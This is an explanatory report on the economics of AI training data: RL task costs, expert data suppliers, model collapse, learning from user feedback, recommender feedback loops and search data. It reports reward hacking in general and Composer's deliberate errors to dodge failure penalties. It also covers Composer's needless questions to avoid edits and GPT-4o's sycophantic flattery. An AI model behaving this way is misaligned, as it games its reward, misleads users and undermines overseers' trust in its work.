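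The two positions are compatible, because a new ability can be very expensive at first and cheap two years later. Epoch AI's reply does not address Ord's argument about information, but that argument doesn't fully explain the poor returns either. If reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less informative than pretraining, it would need 30,000 times the computation to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase in computation would still raise the score by as much as before. For the returns to flatten, the information per token has to keep falling during training, which could happen if attempts keep getting longer.

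### What a task costs

Longer attempts also affect how much a developer should spend on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of the computation for a single task. They expected attempts to average 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000, and priced the computation at $15 per million tokens, the public price of a leading model at the time. With 64 attempts, one training run costs

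500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computation costs $2,400 in total. The people who run Mechanize conclude that it makes little sense to save money on the task, since a bad $100 task wastes all of that computation. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize sells such tasks, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

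Some of their assumptions overstate the cost. A model's public price includes a profit margin, so the computation costs the developer less. If the true cost were a third of the price, the total would be $800. Many tasks are also much shorter. At 100,000 tokens, which was typical when they wrote, the five runs cost only $480 even at the full price. But the total leaves out failed groups of attempts, which teach the model nothing. When those are counted, each group that does teach it something costs about $660 at a pass rate of 2% and about $7,700 at 0.1%, so setting a task at the wrong difficulty can waste more money than the task cost to make.

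Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare for complex software projects. These prices are somewhat lower than Erdil and colleagues predicted, although the interviews took place only a few months into the year their forecast covered. Environments cost extra:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| A simple replica of a website | About $20,000 |
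| A high-quality replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The premium for exclusive use suggests that suppliers expect to sell a typical task to four or five developers. Developers can choose between cheap data that their rivals can also buy and expensive data that only they will have. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas to train an agent that uses a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, which is little for a company of that size.

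Even the largest reported budget for environments is small compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, while OpenAI's computation for research and development in 2026 was projected to cost about $19 billion. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

### Graders that models learn to game

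Interviewees said the main difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher asked how a company could know that contractors were not using language models to write the tasks. Another complained that carelessly built website replicas had too many bugs to be useful for training.

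The quality buyers mentioned most was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, the project's files may include its later history, where a model can find the human fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the tests, so training makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time. Suppliers said removing such shortcuts took many rounds of testing.

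A grader's mistakes matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a grader passes every correct attempt but also passes 2% of the wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, about 2% of the attempts that pass are wrong. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, about half of them are wrong, and training reinforces the errors as strongly as the real successes. Developers want new tasks to have low pass rates, so those tasks need the most accurate graders.

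For many kinds of work, nobody has an accurate grader. Tests can show that a program works, but not that another programmer could maintain it. Developers often have another model grade such work against an expert's list of criteria, called a rubric. This extends reinforcement learning to fields such as law or medicine, but the score is only as reliable as the rubric and the model applying it.

### Paying experts

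Experts also write tasks, solve them and explain their solutions. When a task has no reliable grader but an expert can produce a good answer, imitation is often more practical than reinforcement learning, because it needs only one good example.

This market has grown quickly. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test models. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. In November, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that sales in the latest month had reached $250 million, an annual rate of $3 billion, according to NDTV's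 *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

Mercor's competitors are growing too. Inc. Russia, citing an August 2026 TechCrunch report, put annualized sales at over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, whose rate was $100 million eight months earlier. Adding Mercor's November figure gives a total of more than $4.5 billion a year for the three suppliers. This is only a rough guide to spending on expert data, because the figures come from different months, extrapolate recent sales to a full year and include some customers who don't develop models. It also leaves out experts developers hire directly and other large suppliers such as Surge.

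The money buys little text by pretraining standards. Suppose Mercor pays experts $2 billion a year at $100 an hour, and each writes 500 words an hour. They would produce 10 billion words, or about 13 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of what the small Llama 3 model trained on. Developers must be paying for quality and coverage rather than volume.

Customers outside the AI industry have begun to buy the same service. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, expects companies to train openly available models on their own work, using a fraction of a leading developer's resources. He is advertising his own product, but the economics are plausible for a narrow system. A company that processes a million similar insurance claims can spread the cost of a few thousand training tasks across those claims.

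Some suppliers are also replacing experts with models. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 increasingly automates the production of data such as written descriptions of videos, and can sell the same data to several customers at a gross margin of 80–90%. Errors could accumulate if the models that produce such data learned from earlier data of the same kind.

### Training on generated text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on the output of the previous one. They found that rare cases disappeared first and later generations drifted away from the original data, an effect they called model collapse.

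Rare cases can vanish when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes, on average, one about a rare disease. A new collection of 1,000 documents, generated by a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly, has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none and the developer trains the next model only on the new collection, that model will have no information about the disease and will never write about it, so later models trained the same way can't recover it. Each further generation also risks losing something else.

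Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that model collapse depends on discarding the real data. Their models did not collapse when they kept the real data and added the output of each generation of models to it.

The difference is easy to calculate for a model that only estimates an average, such as people's height. A sample of 1,000 real measurements gives an estimate with some error. If the developer replaces the sample with 1,000 heights generated from that estimate, the new sample adds an independent error of the same typical size. After *k* generations, the expected squared error is *k* times the original. If the developer keeps everything, the samples from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the collection, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then

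1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65 times the original error. After 100 generations, replacing the data has made the squared error 100 times larger, while accumulating it has made the error about 1.6 times larger.

This is reassuring about the future of web text, since developers keep their old collections and add to them. But the accumulated data never gives a better estimate than the original measurements. Generated data improves on real data only if something else comes in with it. In reinforcement learning, the grader supplies new information by separating good attempts from bad ones. When a model rewrites a badly written web page, the facts come from the page. For AlphaFold, DeepMind filtered the generated structures by confidence.

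Generated text can also pass on the results of computation, as when Kim and colleagues trained a small model on an ensemble's output. Their result is good evidence that generated text can be useful when real text is scarce, but the models were small and only one generation was trained on generated text.

Errors that pass through a filter are more dangerous than random ones because they all skew the data the same way. More data cannot average out an error that every generation repeats, which may be why Banko and Brill's automatic labels eventually lowered accuracy.

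### Whether trained skills transfer

The value of a purchased task depends on how much training on it improves a model at other tasks. If practice with one spreadsheet program improved all office work, a few thousand tasks might be enough. If it improved only the model's use of that program, developers would have to buy tasks for each kind of work.

Game-playing systems transferred badly to other tasks. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three games, and Ord notes that training a DeepMind program on one Atari game usually made it harder for the program to learn another.

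Language models should do better because they start with broad knowledge from pretraining. A model that learns to check its work on mathematics problems already knows enough about law to check a contract in the same way. Ord nevertheless expects reinforcement learning to bring narrower gains than pretraining, which taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. Millidge expects large improvements on the rewarded tasks and little change, or slight losses, on others, though neither of them tested this directly.

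Some findings suggest the opposite. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, which concluded that models memorise under supervised training and generalise under reinforcement learning. In Tan and colleagues' own experiment, the model trained with GRPO improved on sums it had never seen. But these were new examples of the same task, and the improvement may not extend to a different task such as writing contracts.

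The progress of commercial models may reflect transfer, but it is hard to interpret. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. By the end of that period, on a test covering 44 occupations, experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human professional's in about 71% of comparisons. But OpenAI was also buying training data in many fields, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from transfer without knowing which occupations it trained for.

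Developers' purchases may be the best evidence available on whether training on mathematics and code improves other abilities. Developers have bought hundreds of website replicas, and Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on fields as far from programming as photography and music. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Companies would have little reason to spend this much on variety if training on mathematics and code improved everything else. There could still be useful transfer, since a developer might buy tasks in a new field only to make a fairly reliable system very reliable.

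Poor transfer would make progress more expensive but might not stop it. Suppose 10,000 kinds of work each needed 500 tasks at $1,000 apiece. The tasks would cost $5 billion, and training on them would cost another $12 billion at Erdil and colleagues' rate of $2,400 per task. The largest developers could plausibly afford that over a few years. They would have more trouble finding people to write five million good tasks, and they could not simply buy accurate graders for work whose quality becomes clear only months later.

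## Learning from what users do

Users do some of this grading for free. When a programmer deletes a suggested line of code, or a customer rephrases a question, the developer gets evidence about how good the system's answer was. If the developer uses that evidence to improve the system, and the improvement brings more use, the developer has a usage loop. Even if the developer can learn from the evidence, the loop may not produce a lasting lead over competitors.

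### From a keystroke to new weights

Suppose a coding assistant suggests three lines of code, and a programmer presses a key to accept them. The assistant logs the suggestion, the code around it, the model version and her response. A minute later she deletes one of the lines, and the assistant logs that too.

The developer then has to turn this record into a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. The reward might be 1 if the user keeps all three lines and slightly less if she keeps two. Any such rule is a guess about what the user wanted, since she may have deleted the line because her plans changed.

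A team that trains a new model on a coding assistant's logs has to correct for which suggestions the old model showed. Programmers could respond only to those suggestions, so the logs contain no responses to the alternatives. If the old model rarely made suggestions in some programming language, there will be few responses in that language, and each may need extra weight.

After a round of reinforcement learning on these rewards, the developer runs the new version through a fixed set of tests. The developer also runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. If the group with the new version keeps more of the code the model writes and complains less, the developer releases that version to everyone. The log then records how users respond to the new model.

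### Ratings and behaviour

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement.

| Signal | Volume | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Low, because rating takes extra effort | People rate for different reasons | Can favour agreeable answers |
| Clicks | Very high | Curiosity and accidents | Favours whatever appears first |
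| Suggested edits that users keep | High | Code may stay because nobody checked it | Can favour short, safe edits |
| Follow-up complaints | Moderate | Software has to recognise a complaint in ordinary text | Misses people who give up silently |

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that implicit feedback costs little to collect and arrives quickly. It also reflects what each person wanted. A paid judge rating results for the search "jaguar" has to guess how many people meant the animal and how many meant the car, while each person searching knows which one they meant. Hiring outside judges is usually impractical for searches of someone's own email or a company's internal files.

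Many noisy signals can carry more information than a few reliable ones. Suppose one conversation in 200 gets a rating, and ratings correctly identify good and bad answers 95% of the time. If good and bad answers are equally common, each rating carries about 0.71 bits of information, so a million conversations yield about 3,600 bits. Suppose every conversation also contains a behavioural hint that is right only 60% of the time. Each hint carries about 0.03 bits, but a million of them yield about 29,000 bits, eight times as much as the ratings.

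This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. As with generated text, more data can't average out an error that is always in the same direction, and clicks on search results contain such an error.

### Position bias in search

People are more likely to click on a search result near the top of the page, partly because they often don't look at the results further down. A search engine that counts every click as evidence of relevance will therefore tend to confirm its own ranking.

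As a rough rule, the result in position *n* gets *n*^−0.8 times as many clicks as it would in first place. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) used this curve because it approximates measured click rates. If lower results get fewer clicks only because fewer people look at them, about 16% as many people see a result in tenth place as see one in first. The table applies the rule to two invented results over 10,000 searches.

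| | Result A, in 1st place | Result B, in 10th place |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers who would find it useful | 30% | 60% |
| Searchers who look at it | 100% | 16% |
| Clicks | 3,000 | About 950 |
| Clicks divided by the share who look | 3,000 | About 6,000 |

The raw clicks make A look three times as useful as B, when B is twice as useful as A. Dividing each click by the chance that the searcher saw the result corrects this. Joachims and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average if every relevant result has some chance of being seen and the developer knows that chance.

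To estimate how often people look at each position in the search results, researchers moved lower results into first place at random for a small share of searches. If a result gets 100 clicks in first place and 16 in tenth place over the same number of searches, people look at tenth place 16% as often. The experiment makes the ranking slightly worse while it runs. Randomising every ranking would remove the need to correct for position, but users would always get bad results.

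The correction makes some of the data noisier. Each click in tenth place, even an accidental one, counts as more than six clicks. If people make a query only 20 times, there is about a 14% chance that nobody clicks on B. Joachims and colleagues reduce this problem by training one ranking model across many queries, so no query has to repeat. But no weighting can help with a result that the search engine never shows.

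Real searchers may also behave differently from the model. Joachims and colleagues reported a substantial improvement when they tested their method on a working search engine. But *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) points out that on a large dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu, none of the four correction methods in the original experiments beat training on uncorrected clicks. Position bias is well established, but a developer can't assume that a standard correction will remove it.

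### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of learning from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change each time they type a character or move the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Each cycle therefore covered about 25 to 33 million requests, though many produced no suggestion.

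Cursor wanted fewer distracting suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it earns an average of

0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

At a 10% chance, the average reward is −0.15. The average is zero at 25%, so a model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is higher than that. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

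The short cycle matters because the training method uses the current model's own suggestions to estimate which changes to the weights would raise the reward. After an update, the existing records come from the previous model, so Cursor has to release the new one to get suitable data. Jain notes that most other developers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

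The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, but users rejected fewer. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 38% of them, or 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

That is a real improvement for someone the editor interrupts hundreds of times a day. The model seems to have mainly got better at withholding suggestions that were likely to be wrong, which is a narrower skill than writing better code. The figures are Cursor's own, and the post doesn't give the starting rates or the size of the test.

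Acceptance is also an imperfect goal. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, a competing assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the final code. Its newer model did 20% better on that measure and 12% better on acceptance, so the apparent size of the improvement depends on the measure.

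### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out longer requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they had begun training the model on real use. They had previously relied on simulated tasks, which reproduce a programmer's computer well. It is much harder to simulate the programmer, who may give vague instructions or object to a solution that passes every test.

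In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of data, which a company with few users would struggle to collect this quickly.

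Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. They give no starting values, so the examples in the table are invented and treat each change as relative.

| Measure | Reported change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% | From 80% to 81.8% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | From 10% to 9.7% |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% | From 20 seconds to 17.9 |

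The first two gains are small. Most users would not notice if one more edit in 55 survived, although across millions of edits it would save a lot of work. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With the example values, about 8,000 independent edits in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, and Cursor has far more traffic than that.

The cause of the gains is harder to determine. A faster assistant annoys people less, so part of the fall in complaints may come from shorter waits rather than better code. The post also doesn't say how many cycles the gains took. An improvement of 2% every five hours would be extraordinary, but 2% over several months would be modest. Gains of that size couldn't continue for long in any case, since ten of them would take the survival rate from 80% to 100%.

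Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained a certain kind of technical error, so the model began to make this error deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting the errors as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and fixed the problem by changing the reward.

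Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a greater risk when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with, because people who want their code fixed are less likely to accept a trick that would pass a simulated test. The second point holds only for tricks that users notice and dislike. Cursor's reward had encouraged the unnecessary questions, and the company found them through its own monitoring.

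Users currently respond to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect the model to take on longer jobs, with people checking on it only every few hours. Responses would then be fewer and slower, but each would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

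People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. OpenAI's main reward had been keeping this tendency in check, and the company believes that the new signals together weakened its influence. An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

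honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*, flattering: 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. Training favours honesty when *w* is 0.35 and flattery when it is 0.45. Several small changes that each look harmless could together push *w* past 0.4.

OpenAI tested the update before release, but its A/B tests relied on measures such as ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. If ratings reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

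OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In one weekend, wide use exposed a problem that weeks of smaller tests might have missed, but by then a very large number of people had talked to the model.

This is good evidence that optimising for user approval can go wrong, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but it would delay the loop's feedback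 by months.

### Recommenders that narrow their own data

A system that chooses what people see also determines what it can later learn about them. If a music service stops recommending jazz to someone who skipped two jazz songs, it may never find out that they would have liked a third.

Chaney and colleagues simulated this with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one, based on an imperfect idea of what they would like and the order in which the recommender listed the items. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true tastes. They measured how alike two users' behaviour had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

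A recommender trained only once made similar users behave slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. Retraining it at every step on choices it had influenced made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and they kept converging without a matching gain in enjoyment of their choices. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally resembled their nearest neighbours more. They plausibly had unusual tastes, which a simple model represents badly.

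The same problem affects tests on old records. If a service recommended popular items last year, last year's choices will make another recommender of popular items look accurate. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record what the system recommended alongside what people chose, so that they can separate the two. In a preliminary experiment, weighting choices much like the search clicks above made users less alike and served them better.

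Tastes can change too. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person's interest in a topic rises a little each time they click on it and falls each time they see it and don't click. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the person's interest. Suppose μ starts at 0, where the chance is 50%, and each response changes it by 0.5. Four more clicks than skips then raise the chance to 88%, and four more skips than clicks lower it to 12%. Two people who began with the same interest in a topic can therefore end up with very different levels of interest through luck.

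Under these assumptions, an accurate recommender narrows people's interests fastest, because it always shows them the topics that are already growing. In the simulations, every system except the random one soon settled on the five items that reinforced themselves most strongly. Showing some items at random usually slows the narrowing, but it can speed it up by helping the system find the most self-reinforcing items sooner. Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily adding new items and limiting how often anyone sees the same one.

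Both studies depend on assumptions about how people behave, and evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of a film-rating site, which found that recommendations and viewing narrowed over time, and a study of Facebook, which found that people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Developers can more safely conclude that as a log of clicks grows, the share that is informative may fall, because more of the log covers items the system already predicted people would like.

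### When retraining settles down

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of performative prediction, in which a model changes the behaviour it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not work because publishing a forecast would change the economy. In the 1950s, other economists replied that a forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review how these ideas apply to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*.

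A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own release produces. Retraining on that data then changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a shift in the data affects the training signal, and γ is how sharply the error curves upward around the best model. Changes to the model die out if people react weakly enough that each change comes back through the data as a smaller one.

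Suppose a website predicts what share of visitors will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. The share who actually watch is 10% plus half of the predicted share, so ε is 0.5. If training minimises the squared error, γ and β are equal and the condition is that ε is below 1. The site first predicts 60%, and 40% of visitors watch. It retrains and predicts 40%, and 30% watch. The next predictions are 30%, 25% and 22.5%, and they approach 20%, where the predicted and actual shares match.

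Now suppose visitors react more strongly, so that the share who watch is 1.5 times the prediction minus 10 percentage points. A prediction of 20% would still come true, but retraining moves nearby predictions further from it. If the site starts by predicting 21%, then after 11 rounds it correctly predicts that everyone will watch. If it starts at 19%, it soon correctly predicts that nobody will. A small difference in the first prediction can lead everyone to watch one video and nobody to watch another that is equally appealing, and the final data will seem to confirm both predictions.

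Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. A stable model also may not have the lowest possible error. In the first version of the example, the stable model's average squared error is 0.16 per visitor. If the site predicted 0% and buried the video, only 10% of visitors would watch, and the error would fall to 0.10. The site would have reduced its error by making visitors more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering and distinguish from learning about them. Falling error in a system that controls what people see is therefore poor evidence that the system has learned anything about them.

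Later work has found that stability is easier to reach than the original condition suggests. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a system that keeps updating will become stable if its average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A stable system is not necessarily desirable, however. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that influence outcomes and whose predictions cannot be distinguished from those outcomes by any practical test, which raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable.

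### Which records developers may use

Developers can't train on everything users type. Consumer services usually let people decide whether their conversations can be used. OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched this off. In August 2025, Anthropic, which had previously not trained on most consumer conversations, began asking users of its Claude models to choose. It keeps the conversations of users who agree for up to five years, and normally keeps other users' conversations for 30 days. The switch allowing training was already on when users saw the request, and many people never change default settings.

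Business contracts restrict training more strictly. By default, neither company trains on data from business customers or from software that uses its models through a paid API. Cursor offers a privacy mode that keeps a customer's code out of training. Business customers insist on such terms because their employees paste in source code, contracts and customers' details, which the business may have no right to share.

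Privacy law also limits training on user data. In the European Union, a developer needs a legal basis for training on personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. People can object if the developer relies on legitimate interest. Information about health, religion or politics has extra protection, and people often discuss all three with a chatbot. They also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to have their data used. Developers can filter out names and other identifying details, but some get through, and it is hard to remove one person's influence from a model after training.

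Together these rules can exclude most of a company's records. Suppose half of all conversations come from business accounts, 30% of consumers opt out, and the developer discards 20% of what remains for privacy reasons. The developer can then use 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%, of the total. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still a very large amount of text.

Excluding these records reduces coverage more than quantity, because they contain much of the work that businesses pay for, such as reviewing contracts, maintaining private software and handling insurance claims. A developer may have millions of conversations about homework and recipes but still have to pay experts to recreate routine accounting work.

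## Whether more users lead to ever better systems

Whether a usage loop gives a company a lasting lead depends on how much the system improves with extra data and how much extra use that improvement attracts. The illustrative model below combines the two. Its numbers don't describe any real product.

### A model of the usage loop

Let D be the amount of data a company has collected. Let quality, Q, be the inverse of avoidable error, so that halving the error doubles quality. If the error falls as a power law,

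Q ∝ D^β

Suppose also that a better system attracts more use, so that new data arrive at a rate proportional to Q^ε. If ε is 2, a system that is 10% better collects 21% more data a day. Combining the two relations gives

dD/dt ∝ D^(βε)

where dD/dt is the rate at which data accumulate. If βε is below 1, data eventually grow as t^(1/(1−βε)) and quality as t^(β/(1−βε)), where t is time. Each doubling then takes longer than the one before. If βε is exactly 1, data double at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If it is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth.

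If β = 0.28, the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models, and ε = 2, then data grow as about t^2.3 and quality as about t^0.64. The company halves its first-year error by year three, again by year nine and again by year 26. With a constant inflow of data, the first halving would take until year 12. The loop is valuable, but it produces steady improvement rather than a take-off.

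For growth to be exponential at this β, ε would have to be about 3.6, meaning that a 10% better system attracts 40% more data. The later refit of the same scaling law puts β at 0.366, so a 10% better system would need to attract only 30% more data. With the refit and ε = 2, quality grows as t^1.4, so improvement would speed up without becoming exponential. The result is therefore sensitive to β, which researchers know only roughly for language models and hardly at all for most products.

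The other exponent, ε, is even harder to measure. Tesla's supervised miles grew about 700-fold between 2021 and 2025, but the company was also selling more cars and offering the software to more owners. The exponent also can't stay constant, because once nearly everyone who might use a product does, further improvement can't attract many more people.

The model also implies that a head start shrinks in proportional terms when βε is below 1. Suppose two companies run the same loop with β = 0.28 and ε = 2, and one starts two years earlier. When the later company is a year old, the leader has 12 times as much data and twice the quality. When the later company is ten years old, the leader has 1.5 times as much data and 12% higher quality. If βε were 1, the proportional lead would stay constant, and if βε were higher, the lead would grow.

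That comparison assumes that how much people use a company's product depends only on that product's quality. Real users compare products, so a company with a slightly better one could attract most of them and collect most of the new data. How much this helps the leader depends on how much the extra data improve its product, which researchers have measured best for search engines.

### Common and rare searches

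In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of past click data that the algorithm could use. The researchers sorted one week of queries by popularity:

| Queries | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
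|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Least popular 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

For 493 of these queries, people rated the results on a seven-point scale without knowing which search engine had produced them. For the three most popular groups of queries, quality rose until Cliqz was using about 20% of its data and then levelled off. For the two rarest groups, quality was much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google and Bing did about as well as Cliqz on popular queries but clearly better on rare ones.

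In search, then, β is close to zero for popular queries and positive for rare ones. Suppose results for a query stop improving after 50 searches. If an engine's users type the query once a week, its results take about a year to reach that point. With 50 times as many users, they take a week. More users mainly improve coverage, by turning rare queries into common ones.

Klein and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But the way Cliqz reduced the data probably exaggerates the effect on rare queries. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks on each page and rounded down, so a page with one recorded click lost it. Deleting a random half of all clicks would have left about half of these pages with their click.

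The share of searches that are rare also depends on the size of the sample. The two rarest groups account for 74% of the searches in the table, but the table covers only people using Cliqz's browser software. A query that appears there once a week may appear hundreds of times on Google. An earlier study by He and colleagues, which used several hundred billion searches from two large engines, described popular queries as the majority of searches. It also found that each addition to a query's history helped less than the one before.

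Other studies support the view that past searches help. Schäfer and Sapi's *Complementarities in learning from data*, as described by Klein and colleagues, used Yahoo records and found that more data made people more likely to click on the top result. Quality also improved faster when the engine could track individual users. The study was observational, so popular queries may have differed from rare ones in other ways. Klein and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment at a smaller Chinese engine that received data from the market leader. Cutting off the data reduced clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions by 4.6%. Its algorithm could adapt to the loss, so the result is closer to what would happen to a company in practice.

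All of these studies find that having more data improves search results, but none measures the rest of the loop, which is how many people switch search engines when the results improve.

### United States v. Google

American courts have had to decide how much Google's data protect it from competition. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, which argues for stronger remedies, quotes his finding that scale was "a key reason why Google is effectively the only genuine choice" as a default search engine.

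This supports part of the usage loop, since an engine with more searches can improve its results and become a more attractive default. But the case was about contracts that made Google the default on phones and browsers. Those contracts brought in users whom quality alone might not have attracted, so Google's market share, above 90% in many countries, doesn't show how strongly users respond to better results.

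Mehta's final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share its web index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). To qualify, competitors must meet security standards, accept audits, present a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security.

Sharing has been slow to start. In May 2026, the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gave late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 as the earliest that competitors were expected to receive data. The government still had to choose privacy safeguards, after which Google would have six months to put them in place. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that Mehta complained about the pace at a hearing on 30 October.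 In November, the technical committee overseeing the remedies told him that Google could also supply search results to companies that make generative AI, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*.

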